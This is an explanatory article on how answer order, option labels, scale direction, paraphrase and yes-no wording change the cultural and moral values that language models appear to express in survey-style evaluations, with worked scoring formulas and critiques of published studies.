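# How question format and phrasing change the cultural values that language models express

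## How a model's cultural values are measured

A large language model writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Companies train these models on vast collections of writing, then train them further to answer users' questions. People now ask them about marriage, work, child-rearing and faith, and the answers contain judgments on which societies differ, such as how far a grown daughter should follow her parents' wishes. Since the early 2020s, researchers have tried to measure those judgments by giving models survey questions that social scientists wrote for people. They treat the replies as the model's cultural values and calculate how closely those replies match a given population's answers. This closeness is usually called cultural alignment. Elicitation is the whole procedure that yields the value: the question, the answer format, the technical settings and the scoring.

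A model's replies often change when only the form of the question changes. A researcher who reverses the order of the options, rewords the question, adds a neutral option or lets the model write freely may get a different result from the same model. Any published figure therefore depends on both the model and the procedure, and researchers need experiments to find out how much each contributes.

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) describes state-funded "sovereign LLM" programmes and national rules that increasingly call for audits of whether a model follows local norms. A ministry that wants a model's advice on family matters to fit its citizens' views has to measure the views the model expresses, change the model, and measure again. If the score depends on whether "strongly agree" comes first or last, a developer can pass the audit without changing the advice that any citizen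 gets, and a model that serves citizens well can fail. Even a reliable survey score would not cover everything that alignment to a community requires.

### One question, from survey to score

The question "How important is religion in your life?" comes from the World Values Survey, whose interviewers read out four answers: very important, rather important, not very important, and not at all important. Under the questionnaire used from 2017 to 2021, interviewers do not read out "don't know", but they record it if a respondent volunteers it. A model often cannot give that answer, because many researchers use a forced choice, a format in which it must pick one listed option and cannot abstain or stay neutral.

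Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, kept the survey question's original wording, numbered the options from 1 (very important) to 4 (not at all important), and told the model to reply with only the number. In other versions, they reversed the numbering or asked for the exact text of the option. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, replaced "your life" with "human life", since models tend to reject questions about their personal lives, and ended the prompt with "Say a number from 1 to 4 and nothing else." Replacing "your life" changes the question's meaning, because a person can find religion unimportant to herself but very important in human life.

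Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, first gave the model the role of an average person from a named country. Instructing a model to answer as, or on behalf of, a community is called steering, and it shows how well the model imitates members of that community, such as Egyptians or Danes. When the prompt names no community or persona, the answer reflects the model's default stance.

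A model's answers also depend on its settings. The model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and software picks from those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always takes the likeliest piece, which is called greedy decoding. Khan and colleagues used temperature zero, ran each question three times and averaged the results. Answers can vary even at zero because of how providers batch requests on their hardware. Didenko and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 runs at temperature zero gave 80 different texts.

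Libovický found that the decoding method can greatly change how closely a model's values match a population's. He compared one Mistral model with American respondents by mean squared difference, the average of the squared gaps between the model's scores and the population's. When the model reasoned before each answer, the difference was 0.022 with many answers sampled at a moderate temperature and 0.188 with greedy decoding. On the same measure, the United States and Britain differ by 0.009, and Germany and Iran by 0.069. Libovický tested only small models, with seven to nine billion parameters, so the decoding method may matter less in larger ones. He also found that the estimate took about 100 sampled answers to stabilize, while most earlier studies had used between one and ten.

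A person or a program must then read the reply. Sukiennik and colleagues extracted the number and ignored any explanation around it. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, searched the text for exactly one of the listed options and marked replies that opened with "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" as invalid. Dropping invalid replies affects the result, because the average then covers only the questions the model answered. Open-ended answers, which are free text with no options to pick from, require more judgment because a person or a second model has to decide which position each one expresses.

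To compare questions with scales of different lengths, researchers convert each rating to a number between 0 and 1:

score = (rating − lowest possible rating) / (highest possible rating − lowest possible rating)

"Rather important" is option 2 of 4, so its score is (2 − 1) / (4 − 1), or 0.33, on a scale where 0 means "very important". To make higher scores mean more religious, a researcher subtracts the score from 1, which gives 0.67. When the options are listed in reverse order, "rather important" becomes option 3, and the researcher has to recode it before comparing answers. Otherwise, every reversal of the scale would look like a change in values.

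The last step is to compare the model's answers with people's. In the United States 42% of adults call religion very important in their lives, and in Vietnam 26% do, according to Pew's *Religion's Importance Varies Around the World*. Pew Research Center's *Believing in Spirits and Life After Death Is Common Around the World* (2025) reports about nine in ten in Kenya and Sri Lanka. Calculating an average score requires the counts for all four answers. The question on leisure time, which is in the same group of World Values Survey questions and has the same options, provides an example. The World Values Survey (2024) lists 1,007 Americans who answered "very important", 1,286 "rather important", 268 "not very important" and 21 "not at all important". On an evenly spaced scale from 0 for "not at all important" to 1 for "very important", they average 0.757. The German counts, which the World Values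 Survey (2023) gives as 576, 826, 115 and 7, average 0.764.

The United States and Germany are less than 0.01 apart on this question. A model that moves up one option from "rather important" goes from 0.667 to 1, a change more than forty times the gap between the two countries. Most pairs of countries differ more than these two on most questions. Across 180 questions and 15 countries, Khan and colleagues found a standard deviation between countries of 0.114, which they use as a yardstick for the effects of format changes. One step on a four-point scale is still about three times as large as that standard deviation.

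Averages also hide disagreement within a country. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, therefore compared whole distributions. They read off the probability that the model gave to each option and set it against the share of people in a country who chose that option:

similarity = average over all questions of (1 − Jensen-Shannon distance between the two distributions)

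The Jensen-Shannon distance is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians chose it. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer will not closely match a population whose answers are divided, whichever answer that is.

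### The survey instruments

The World Values Survey is an international research project that has interviewed people about family, religion, work and politics since 1981. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used its data to place countries on a map with two axes. According to the survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), the axis from traditional to secular-rational values tracks how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society, and the axis from survival to self-expression values tracks how independent people are of kinship obligations when they plan their lives. According to *Inglehart's values*, the questions behind the first axis cover topics such as national pride, respect for authority and whether children should learn obedience, and the topics behind the second include happiness and political action.

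Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, described national cultures on six dimensions: power distance (how far people accept unequal power), individualism against collectivism, masculinity against femininity, uncertainty avoidance, long-term against short-term orientation, and indulgence against restraint. His Values Survey Module has 24 questions, four of which feed each dimension. Sukiennik and colleagues give the scoring rule as

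dimension score = λ₁(Q₁ − Q₂) + λ₂(Q₃ − Q₄) + C

where the Qs are the answers, Hofstede fixed the weights λ₁ and λ₂, and the constant C moves the result into a convenient range. Since the rule works on differences, a model that marks every question one step higher keeps the same score, while a change in a single answer enters the score multiplied by its weight.

Durmus and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic assembled GlobalOpinionQA to test language models. It contains 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, along with the answers people gave in each country. The researchers warn that these surveys were not designed for language models, so their validity as a measure of models is limited.

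The psychologist Shalom Schwartz built the Portrait Values Questionnaire around ten basic values, including tradition, security and self-direction. It measures these values indirectly. Each item describes a person in a sentence or two, and respondents rate how similar they are to that person, using a six-point scale in the common 40-item version. Didenko and colleagues cite evidence that the questionnaire's text has appeared in training data, in which case a model may recognise the test.

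The Political Compass Test is a website quiz with 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents choose among "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers places them on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Eleven of the propositions deal with religion or sex, so the test overlaps with cultural surveys. Much of the evidence on question format comes from this test. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that its theoretical grounding is thin. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) still uses it for large-scale comparison, but notes that fixed choices miss much of what a free answer would show.

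Scores from these instruments do not convert into one another. Didenko and colleagues stress that a score on one of Schwartz's values has no equivalent on the Inglehart-Welzel map. Two studies can therefore disagree about a model simply because they used different theories of culture.

### Kinds of stability

"Stable" can mean at least five things, depending on what the researcher varies.

| What varies | Example with the religion question |
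|---|---|
| The run | The researcher sends the identical prompt again |
| The option order | "Not at all important" comes first instead of last |
| The paraphrase | "How much does religion matter to you?" replaces the original question |
| The format | The model writes a paragraph, or gets a neutral option |
| The task | The model writes a news article about a church closure |

If a model's answer changes between identical runs, the change is noise. If the answer changes when the options are reordered or the question is faithfully paraphrased, the change is hard to see as anything but measurement error, because the question still means the same thing. Changes of format are harder to judge, since adding a neutral option gives the model an answer it could not give before. There is even less reason to expect consistent answers across tasks, because a columnist and a hiring manager may have good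 reason to weigh the same value differently. In a hiring task, Khan and colleagues rewrote job applicants' cover letters to sound, for example, individualist or collectivist, and had models rate them.

Repeating the same prompt can make a model's values look stable even when rewording the prompt would change its answers. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues) found that standard generation settings barely affected models' scores, while the phrasing of the prompt could change them significantly.

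### Flip rate and level shift

Two numbers describe how a model's scores change when a test changes from form A to form B. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the model's scores on question i under forms A and B, recoded so that the same score always means the same answer, and let n be the number of questions.

flip rate = (number of questions where aᵢ ≠ bᵢ) / n

level shift = (average of all bᵢ) − (average of all aᵢ)

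Take five invented questions with four options each, where 1 is the most traditional answer and 0 the least.

| Question | Form A | Form B |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of religion | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Pride in one's country | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Obedience in children | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Divorce is wrong | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Respect for elders | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Two answers in five have changed, a flip rate of 40%, but the level shift is zero, so the model looks perfectly stable if only the average is considered. Its answers under form A express strong religious belief and rather weak attachment to its country, and its answers under form B express the reverse. This difference matters a good deal to a user who asks about religion.

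The flip rate alone misleads too. If just one of the five answers jumps from 0 to 1, the flip rate is a modest 20%, but the average rises by 0.20, well above the 0.114 that separates countries in the data of Khan and colleagues. On a scale from 0 to 1 the level shift can never exceed the flip rate, in either direction, since no single answer can move by more than 1. It can fall anywhere below that, depending on whether the changes pull together or cancel. (Whether several models keep their rank order while all their scores move is another matter, and neither number captures it.)

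Both numbers need a baseline. If 10% of answers already differ between two runs of the identical prompt, a flip rate of 15% between two forms is weak evidence that the form changed the answers. The size of a flip also depends on the number of options. A flip on a ten-point scale may be a move from 6 to 7, while a flip on a two-option question is always a reversal.

Published studies do not always make clear which quantity they report. Khan and colleagues describe one measure in the text as the share of questions on which the answer changed, but in a caption as a proportion of the largest possible shift. They describe their other measure as the difference between two average ratings, but their printed formula multiplies each average by its group's share of the sample before subtracting, so with two equally large groups it would give half that difference.

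## Answer order, option labels and scale direction

When a model answers "A" to a question about religion, it may have compared the four options, or it may answer "A" to almost any question. Researchers distinguish two biases that can cause the second pattern. Position bias is a tendency to pick an option because of its place in the list, and label bias is a tendency to pick an option because of its letter or number. Option A normally comes first, so both biases lead to the same answer. Reordering the answers shows that a model is biased but not which bias it has, because whichever answer moves to the top also becomes option A.

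*Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) tests what models know about teaching. The researchers moved the correct answer through all four positions and found that some models avoided option D, but they could not tell whether those models avoided the letter or the last position.

### Telling place from letter

In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models on knowledge questions, where the correct answer shows what an unbiased model should pick. On 1,000 questions with the correct answers spread evenly over the four letters, LLaMA-30B picked A 34.6% of the time and D only 15.8%. Its score rose from 53.1% to 68.2% when every correct answer was moved to A, and fell to 41.2% when every correct answer was moved to D. The preferred letter varied between models, and gpt-3.5-turbo leaned towards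 C.

One experiment shuffled the option letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C. Because each letter could appear in any position, a preference for a position no longer favoured any letter, and any remaining imbalance between letters had to be label bias. Another experiment removed the letters and had the model choose the option's text, which left only position bias.

To measure the imbalance, they grouped the questions by the letter of the correct answer, calculated the share the model got right in each group, and took the standard deviation of those shares. It is zero if the model does equally well whichever letter is correct. For gpt-3.5-turbo on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, the standard deviation was 5.5 points in the ordinary format, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with no letters. Most of that model's bias therefore came from the letters.

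Position bias remained pronounced in LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B. In two Llama 2 models, removing the option letters slightly increased the imbalance on two of the three tests, which suggests that position bias and letter bias had partly cancelled each other. Warning gpt-3.5-turbo that the options were in random order did not help (6.1 points), and letting it reason first helped only a little (4.5 points).

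These models are now three years old, and *Look at the Text* (2024) objects that much of this early work measured only the probability of the first token of the answer, usually the option letter. A model trained to follow instructions may be more consistent in the answer it writes than that probability suggests. There is also reason to expect worse results on values than on knowledge, because knowing the correct answer can counteract a model's preference for a letter, and a question about religion has no correct answer.

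### Survey questions in random order

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a yearly government survey, to 43 models ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The questions cover facts about the respondent, such as sex, health insurance and income, so the study bears on survey method more than on values. The researchers read off the probability that each model gave to each answer letter, as Durmus and colleagues did with opinion questions, and then repeated the questions with the answers in every possible order (or a large sample of orders, where there were too many). Their measure of bias towards A was

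A-bias = (probability of picking "A", averaged over all orders) − 1/k

where k is the number of options. An unbiased model scores zero. A model that always picks A on a two-option question scores 0.5.

All the models showed substantial A-bias, a tendency to choose the option labelled A, and those with a few billion parameters or fewer gave the same letter almost every time. Training to follow instructions did not weaken the bias. It also remained when the researchers moved the letter A to other places in the list, which suggests that the label causes it rather than the position. People show order effects too, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that A-bias is different from the human preference for whichever option comes first. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) tested nine models for five known human biases and found no model that matched people on all five.

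The bias can determine which population a model seems to represent. With GPT-2, reversing "male" and "female" could change the apparent population from having too many men to having too many women.

Averaging over all the orders removes this distortion, but it left the untuned models giving roughly equal probability to every option, both on questions where the US population is evenly split and on questions where nearly everyone gives the same answer. On average, the models' answers were no closer to those of the American public than to an even spread. Models trained to follow instructions varied more between questions, but the training moved only those above 70 billion parameters closer to the census figures.

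This is a problem for studies that rank countries or groups by their similarity to a model, because a model that spreads its answers evenly will look most like the population whose answers are most evenly spread. On the World Values Survey question about leisure time, for example, 39% of American respondents and 42% of German respondents would have to change their answer to make the four answers equally common. A model that picked at random would therefore appear slightly more American than German on this question. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern in other surveys that earlier studies had used, and they argue that it explains many claims about whose opinions models represent.

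Part of the drift towards a uniform distribution comes from averaging over answer orders. If a model always picks option A, and each answer appears as option A equally often, every answer gets an equal share. An even average can therefore come from a model that has no preference between the answers or from one that ignores their content.

The direction of the bias is less clear for questions about values. According to a review by Didenko and colleagues, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025) report a recency bias on World Values Survey items, meaning that models tend to pick options near the end of the list. The review also cites Shen and colleagues, who gave the World Values Survey to ten models and found substantial selection bias however they scored the answers. A bias towards option A and a bias towards the last option would move a score in opposite directions, so researchers cannot apply one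 correction to every model and have to measure the bias in each.

### Reversing the scale

Khan and colleagues tested scale direction on cultural and political questions with much larger models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. GlobalOpinionQA lists some scales from high to low and others from low to high, so they first put the scales of their 180 four-option questions in the same direction. They then asked each question with its scale in both directions.

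Both versions numbered the options from 1 to 4 down the page, so reordering the answers changed each one's position and number together. The test therefore cannot separate position bias from label bias. A model might also treat a higher number as meaning "more", regardless of the text next to it.

In a second comparison, the list stayed the same, but the prompt asked for either the number of the answer or its exact words. The difference is trivial for a person, but it changes the first piece of text a model must produce, which is "2" in one case and "Rather" in the other. Any preference the model has for certain numbers can directly affect its answer only when it replies with a number.

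All five models changed their answers significantly when only the presentation changed. The effect of format frequently exceeded the researchers' benchmark of 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. This suggests that reversing a scale can shift a model's answers by more than the difference between typical countries, though that interpretation depends on how the researchers calculated the effect.

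They call their measure a weighted mean difference and print it as

effect = |w₁μ₁ − w₂μ₂|

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average scores under the two formats and w₁ and w₂ are the shares of all answers that belong to each format. Every question appears in both formats, so each share should be one half, which is why the formula gives only half the raw difference.

Suppose a model averages 0.60 with the scale in one direction and 0.40 with the scale reversed. The raw difference is 0.20, but the printed formula halves it to 0.10, which is below the benchmark of 0.114. The benchmark is an ordinary standard deviation and is not halved, so the raw difference has to reach 0.228 to meet the benchmark.

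The shifts can be compared directly with 0.114 if the researchers calculated the plain difference that their text describes. If they used the printed formula instead, they reported shifts half as large as the actual ones. Their claim that the shifts often exceed 0.114 holds either way. The significance tests also hold, because they apply the same calculation to randomly shuffled answers.

The choice matters more for what the benchmark means. A standard deviation describes how far countries typically lie from the average of all countries, and two countries picked at random are typically further apart than that. If 0.114 is the standard deviation of the countries' scores, the typical gap between two countries is about 0.114 × √2, or 0.16. A raw shift of 0.114 is smaller than this gap, and a raw shift of 0.228 is well above it. The claim that format moves a model by more than the typical gap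 between two countries is therefore safe for effects just above the benchmark only if the researchers used the printed formula.

The formula can also show an effect where there is none if the groups are unequal. If a model gives more unusable replies in one format, so that the shares of valid replies are 0.55 and 0.45, two identical averages of 0.60 produce an effect of |0.33 − 0.27|, or 0.06. A plain difference of averages, reported with the number of valid replies, would avoid both problems.

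### Counterbalancing

The usual remedy for order effects is counterbalancing: the researcher asks the same question under every option order and averages the answers. If a model gives extra probability to the first slot, each answer benefits equally, and the advantage cancels out. For one answer on a list, the corrected probability is

corrected probability of an answer = average, over all orders, of the probability the model gives to the letter that answer carries in that order

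Four options have 24 possible orders and five have 120, so testing every order takes many prompts. Zheng and colleagues reduced the number by rotating the list. With four options, four prompts are enough for every answer to appear once in each position. A question with two options needs only two prompts.

Rotating the answer order works badly for Likert scales. A rotated list would run "rather important, not very important, not at all important, very important", which would look odd and might change how a model treats the question. Reversing the scale keeps it readable, but the second of the four answers then appears only second or third, so it never benefits from any preference the model has for the first position.

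Even so, counterbalancing is often the only correction available. Removing the option letters lowers most models' accuracy on knowledge tests, which suggests that they handle questions without letters less well. Zheng and colleagues also proposed estimating a model's preference for each letter from a small sample of questions and dividing it out of the rest. This requires the model's probabilities, which Didenko and colleagues point out are rarely provided by companies offering models online. They also cite a comparison by Wang and colleagues in which, for a fixed budget, counterbalancing the order gave slightly better agreement than repeatedly sampling one order (62.5% against 60.9% for GPT-4, and 58.7% against 55.6% for ChatGPT).

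### When averaging hides the bias

*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) describes a student who always marks the first option without reading the exam. If an examiner swaps the options on half the exams, the student will choose each answer exactly half the time, and the examiner may mistake this for balanced judgment.

Researchers wrote 18 dilemmas, each with two defensible options, such as loyalty against fairness or tradition against innovation, and put them to nine models in Korean. Each model had to answer each dilemma with A or B, 20 times with the options in one order and 20 times with the options swapped. On one dilemma, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 answered B all 40 times, so it chose each option exactly half the time and scored 0.50. A model that found the two options equally good would score about the same. On the same dilemma, another Anthropic model,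 Claude Fable 5, changed its letter when the options were swapped and chose the same side 93% of the time.

Researchers often summarise such results with a single number for how firmly a model takes sides. Won and colleagues use an extremity index:

extremity = average over all questions of |P − 0.5| × 2

P is the share of draws in which the model chose a given side. The index is 1 if the model always takes the same side on each question and 0 if it splits every question evenly. The dilemma above contributes 0.86 to Fable 5's index and 0 to Opus 4.8's.

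To find out what a low index means, the researchers checked each question for position lock, counting it as locked if the model's most common answer letter was the same under both answer orders. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was locked on all 18 dilemmas and had an extremity of 0.06. Opus 4.8 was locked on 11 and had an extremity of 0.34. On the other seven, where its letter followed the content of the answer, its extremity was 0.62, so its low overall figure mostly reflects questions on which the test measured no preference.

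Some locks will appear by chance. A model with no preference, drawing 20 answers in each order, has a 41.2% chance of a majority for A and the same chance of a majority for B. The probability of a majority for the same letter in both orders is 2 × 0.412², or 0.339, so about six of the 18 dilemmas would be expected to show a lock by chance. Opus 4.8 had 11, which is clearly more. Claude Sonnet 5 had nine, which the researchers do not count as an established lock.

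The lock also depended on how the researchers reached the model.

| Access to Claude Opus 4.8 | Share of dilemmas locked | Extremity |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's subscription client | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| Direct programming interface (API) | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Direct API with reasoning enabled | 0.22 | 0.64 |

An auditor would report weak preferences in the first setting and fairly strong ones in the second. The subscription client adds hidden instructions that the researchers could not reproduce, so they cannot say exactly what causes the difference. The role of reasoning is also less clear than the table might suggest. Reasoning was off in the first two settings. Turning it on did not raise extremity, but Opus 4.8 still reasoned on only 127 of 720 draws.

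Of the three lock figures (0.61, 0.39 and 0.22), only 0.61 is clearly above the chance level of 0.339. The other two also depend on how ties are scored. Each includes one dilemma on which the letters split evenly in one order, and counting those dilemmas as locked would raise the figures to 0.44 and 0.28. The drop from 0.61 is large enough to remain under either scoring rule. The smaller drop from 0.39 to 0.22 is a difference of three dilemmas.

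Across the nine models, the share of locked dilemmas and the extremity index have a correlation of −0.986, but Won and colleagues warn that much of this follows from the definitions. A locked dilemma has a P near 0.5 and adds almost nothing to extremity, so extremity can hardly exceed one minus the locked share. For Opus 4.8 that ceiling is 0.39, and the model scored 0.34. Any set of models with different shares of locked dilemmas would show a strong negative correlation. How firmly a model takes sides on the dilemmas where it is not locked is more informative.

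Six of the nine models had an extremity between 0.77 and 0.95, which means they kept strong preferences after counterbalancing. GPT-5.5 had the highest extremity and was locked on no dilemma. The drift towards uniform answers that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found in older models therefore does not occur in every model, although the two studies used different questions, and one measured probabilities while the other counted replies. Locking may also be becoming less common in some settings. Claude Opus 5, a later model, was locked on at most one of the 18 dilemmas in English, and on three in Korean with different reasoning settings. The extremity and locking results all come from 18 dilemmas that the researchers wrote themselves and did not validate as a scale.

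Their remedy requires no extra testing, since a counterbalanced test already records the letters under both orders. A researcher can report the share of locked questions next to the score and wait to interpret a low score until they have ruled out both chance and lock as its cause. Locking is less of a problem for clear disagreements between models. A locked model's result is near 0.5, so if two models are well away from 0.5 on opposite sides, both must be responding to the content. GPT-5.5 and Grok-3 disagreed in this way on ten of the 18 dilemmas.

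### Following a norm when it is option A or option B

In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) test models on choices closer to everyday cultural advice. In each scenario, the model must choose between a local norm and a personal wish, such as waiting for the host before eating or starting while the food is hot. They randomised the order of the two options in their main benchmark. They also tested five small models, with four to eight billion parameters, showing the norm-following answer once as option A and once as option B. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each model followed the norm when asked what it would personally do.

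| Model | Norm is option A | Norm is option B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 93 | 68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77 | 78 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 62 | 43 |
| Mistral-7B | 58 | 81 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 42 | 88 |

OLMo-2-7B's score moved by 46 points. Since both versions used the same scenarios, it must have changed its answer on at least 46% of them. When asked what would be socially appropriate, Mistral-7B showed the opposite order effect, following the norm more often when it was option A (94% against 81%). A correction based on one kind of question would have worsened its score on the other kind.

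Borah and colleagues' own figures make it hard to accept, for the five models they audited, their main-text claim that option position does not primarily drive the models' decisions. In eight of the ten comparisons (five models, two questions each), the gap was at least 13 points and statistically significant. By comparison, country context, which they treat as an important influence, produced a shift of 7.8% in their main experiments. Larger models may do better, but the audit did not include any.

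OLMo-2-7B follows local norms the least of the five models when the norm is option A, and the most when it is option B. Randomising the order prevents a consistent bias in the benchmark, but it also hides this difference in an average of 65%, which looks like moderate adherence to local norms.

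## Paraphrase and translation of the question

Researchers who reword a question, rather than only reorder its options, have to claim that its meaning stayed the same. That claim is safer for some changes than for others.

Asking for a model's "view" on a statement instead of its "opinion" barely changes the question. Rewording the statement itself is riskier. Many people would agree that "children should listen to their parents" but hesitate over "children should obey their parents". Reversing a statement does not always reverse the answer. Anyone who thinks divorce is wrong should deny that it is acceptable, but a person with mixed feelings may half agree with both statements. Translation replaces every word, and the nearest French or Arabic word for "obedience" may sound warmer or harsher than the English one. If an answer changes after a verb is swapped, the model is almost certainly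 at fault. If it changes after a translation, the translator may be at fault, or the new answer may suit the people who speak that language.

### A different verb in the instruction

In January 2024, Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, all at temperature zero. Each prompt opened with a question such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition", followed by the proposition and usually the four options. To test paraphrases, they wrote ten versions of the opening question and kept everything else the same. They ran this test on Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, which had given the most usable answers when forced to choose.

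The test's two axes run from −10 to 10, and negative numbers mean economically left on one and socially libertarian on the other. When the prompt asked for Mistral's "perspective", the model scored −3.6 on the economic axis and −5.2 on the social axis. When the prompt asked how it "perceives" the proposition, it scored −6.0 and −3.5. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 and −1.9 when asked how it perceives the proposition, and −3.2 and −4.4 when told to "state" its opinion. Each model moved a distance of about three points, which is more than the gap between Joe Biden and Donald Trump as the test's website placed them before the 2020 election, though the website evidently placed the two men fairly close together. Neither model ever left the libertarian-left quadrant.

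Rephrasing the question reversed some individual answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when asked for its thoughts, but disagreed when asked for its view. Mistral gave contradictory answers of this kind on 14 of the 62 propositions, and GPT-3.5 did so on 23.

Those counts measure how many propositions received contradictory answers, not how often the answers changed. A proposition counts as contradictory if even one of the ten wordings produces a different verdict, so adding wordings can only raise the count. On each of GPT-3.5's 23 contradictory propositions, between one and five of the ten answers went against the majority. Across all 62 propositions, that is between 4% and 19% of its answers, compared with between 2% and 11% for Mistral. The contradictions also cluster, as GPT-3.5 never switched sides on the other 39 propositions, whatever the verb.

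Röttger and colleagues reviewed 12 earlier papers that used the same test, and only three had checked robustness beyond repeating a prompt. In one of the three, Feng and colleagues (2023) paraphrased both the instruction and the propositions, and GPT-3.5 looked fairly steady, the most stable of their models. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found similar fragility in tasks that ask a model to choose between two moral cases. Renaming "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" changed the responses, and Oh and Demberg conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgements do not hold up.

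### Rewording the facts of a case

Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 are now almost three years old. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) reports a paraphrase test on three newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The test used 50 clinical dilemmas, each a choice between two medically reasonable recommendations that favour different values, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient against his will or let him go.

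The researchers separated the neutral background in each case description from the phrases that carry a value, such as what the patient wants. They rewrote each of these phrases at five levels of intensity, with the share of words changed ranging from 20% to 100%, and put each new phrase back with the other phrases unchanged. They gave every version to each model ten times. The flip rate was the share of answers that differed from the majority answer to the original text.

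A low flip rate alone would be ambiguous, because a model that ignored the rewritten phrases would also rarely change its answer. Chandak and colleagues therefore added a control that reverses the value in a phrase, so that a patient who wanted treatment A now wants treatment B. A model that uses the phrases should change its answer more often in this control than when the phrases are only reworded.

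| Version of the case | Mean flip rate |
|---|---|
| Original text, asked again | 3% |
| Paraphrase, at every intensity | below 9% |
| Value reversed | 23% |

The models clearly read the phrases, but they kept their original recommendation about three times in four after the reversal. This is not necessarily a failing, because each case involves several conflicting values and a patient's changed wish may not outweigh the others.

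Chandak and colleagues found no significant difference between the pooled paraphrases and the 3% baseline (p = 0.58). Flips became slightly more common as more words changed (p = 0.002), but this trend explains less than 0.3% of the variation. I would not read the first result as proof that paraphrasing has no effect, because it comes from a test that compares ranks. Such a test can miss a few cases that flip often if most cases never flip under either condition. The effect is small, at most six points above the baseline, compared with 20 for a reversed value.

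These results don't show that newer models no longer have the problem that Röttger and colleagues found. Below 9% is lower than the worst case for GPT-3.5, but it overlaps with the range of 4% to 19%. Röttger and colleagues also reworded only the instruction, whereas Chandak and colleagues reworded only the story, so a model could pass either test and fail the other.

### When "yes" means acting and when it means refraining

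Suppose someone asks a model whether to report a relative's tax fraud, and the model says no. Another person in the same situation asks whether to keep quiet about it, and the model again says no. The model has advised the first person to stay silent and the second to speak up.

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave realistic moral dilemmas to several models and to people, starting with 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. Models endorsed inaction over action more strongly than people did, a tendency called omission bias. In a second study, every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", so the phrasing influenced the decision even when the physical action was the same. People showed no such tendency. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*,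 the models' tendency appeared across different prompting methods and types of dilemma.

With only one phrasing, the two biases are impossible to tell apart. If "no" means leaving things alone, both push the same way and the model looks extremely cautious. If "no" means stepping in, they pull against each other. Asking both ways separates them. Let p₁ be the probability that the model backs a given course when "yes" means backing it, and p₂ the probability when "no" means backing it. Then

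stance = p₁ + p₂ − 1

wording pull = p₁ − p₂

A model that always backs the course has a stance of 1 and a pull of 0. A model that always answers "no" has a stance of 0 and a pull of −1. (A stance of 0 is therefore as ambiguous as a counterbalanced score of 0.50.)

These formulas come from *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026). Huang asked ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google whether they approve of a course of action and whether they oppose it. The main results cover 18 dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning switched off, had a pull of −0.91 when the prompt listed "yes" before "no". Huang also reversed the order, which made it possible to split this figure into −0.70 for the word and −0.21 for its position. These values imply a pull of −0.49 when "no" came first. Huang could read fewer of this model's replies than planned, so the exact sizes are less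 certain than the direction.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, had a pull of only −0.08 and would pass this check. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B and balanced the letters and their order, the model favoured the affirmative answer by 0.42, whether that meant approving or opposing. On a questionnaire of statements to agree or disagree with, a model with this bias will seem to hold whatever views the statements express. Relabelling or reordering the options will not correct this, so the researcher has to include statements that express opposing views.

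Röttger and colleagues describe an older test in which Hartmann and colleagues (2023) negated the Political Compass propositions. GPT-3.5 still came out left and libertarian, but much closer to the centre. A consistent lean towards agreeing or disagreeing may explain the shift, though clumsy negation could also have caused it.

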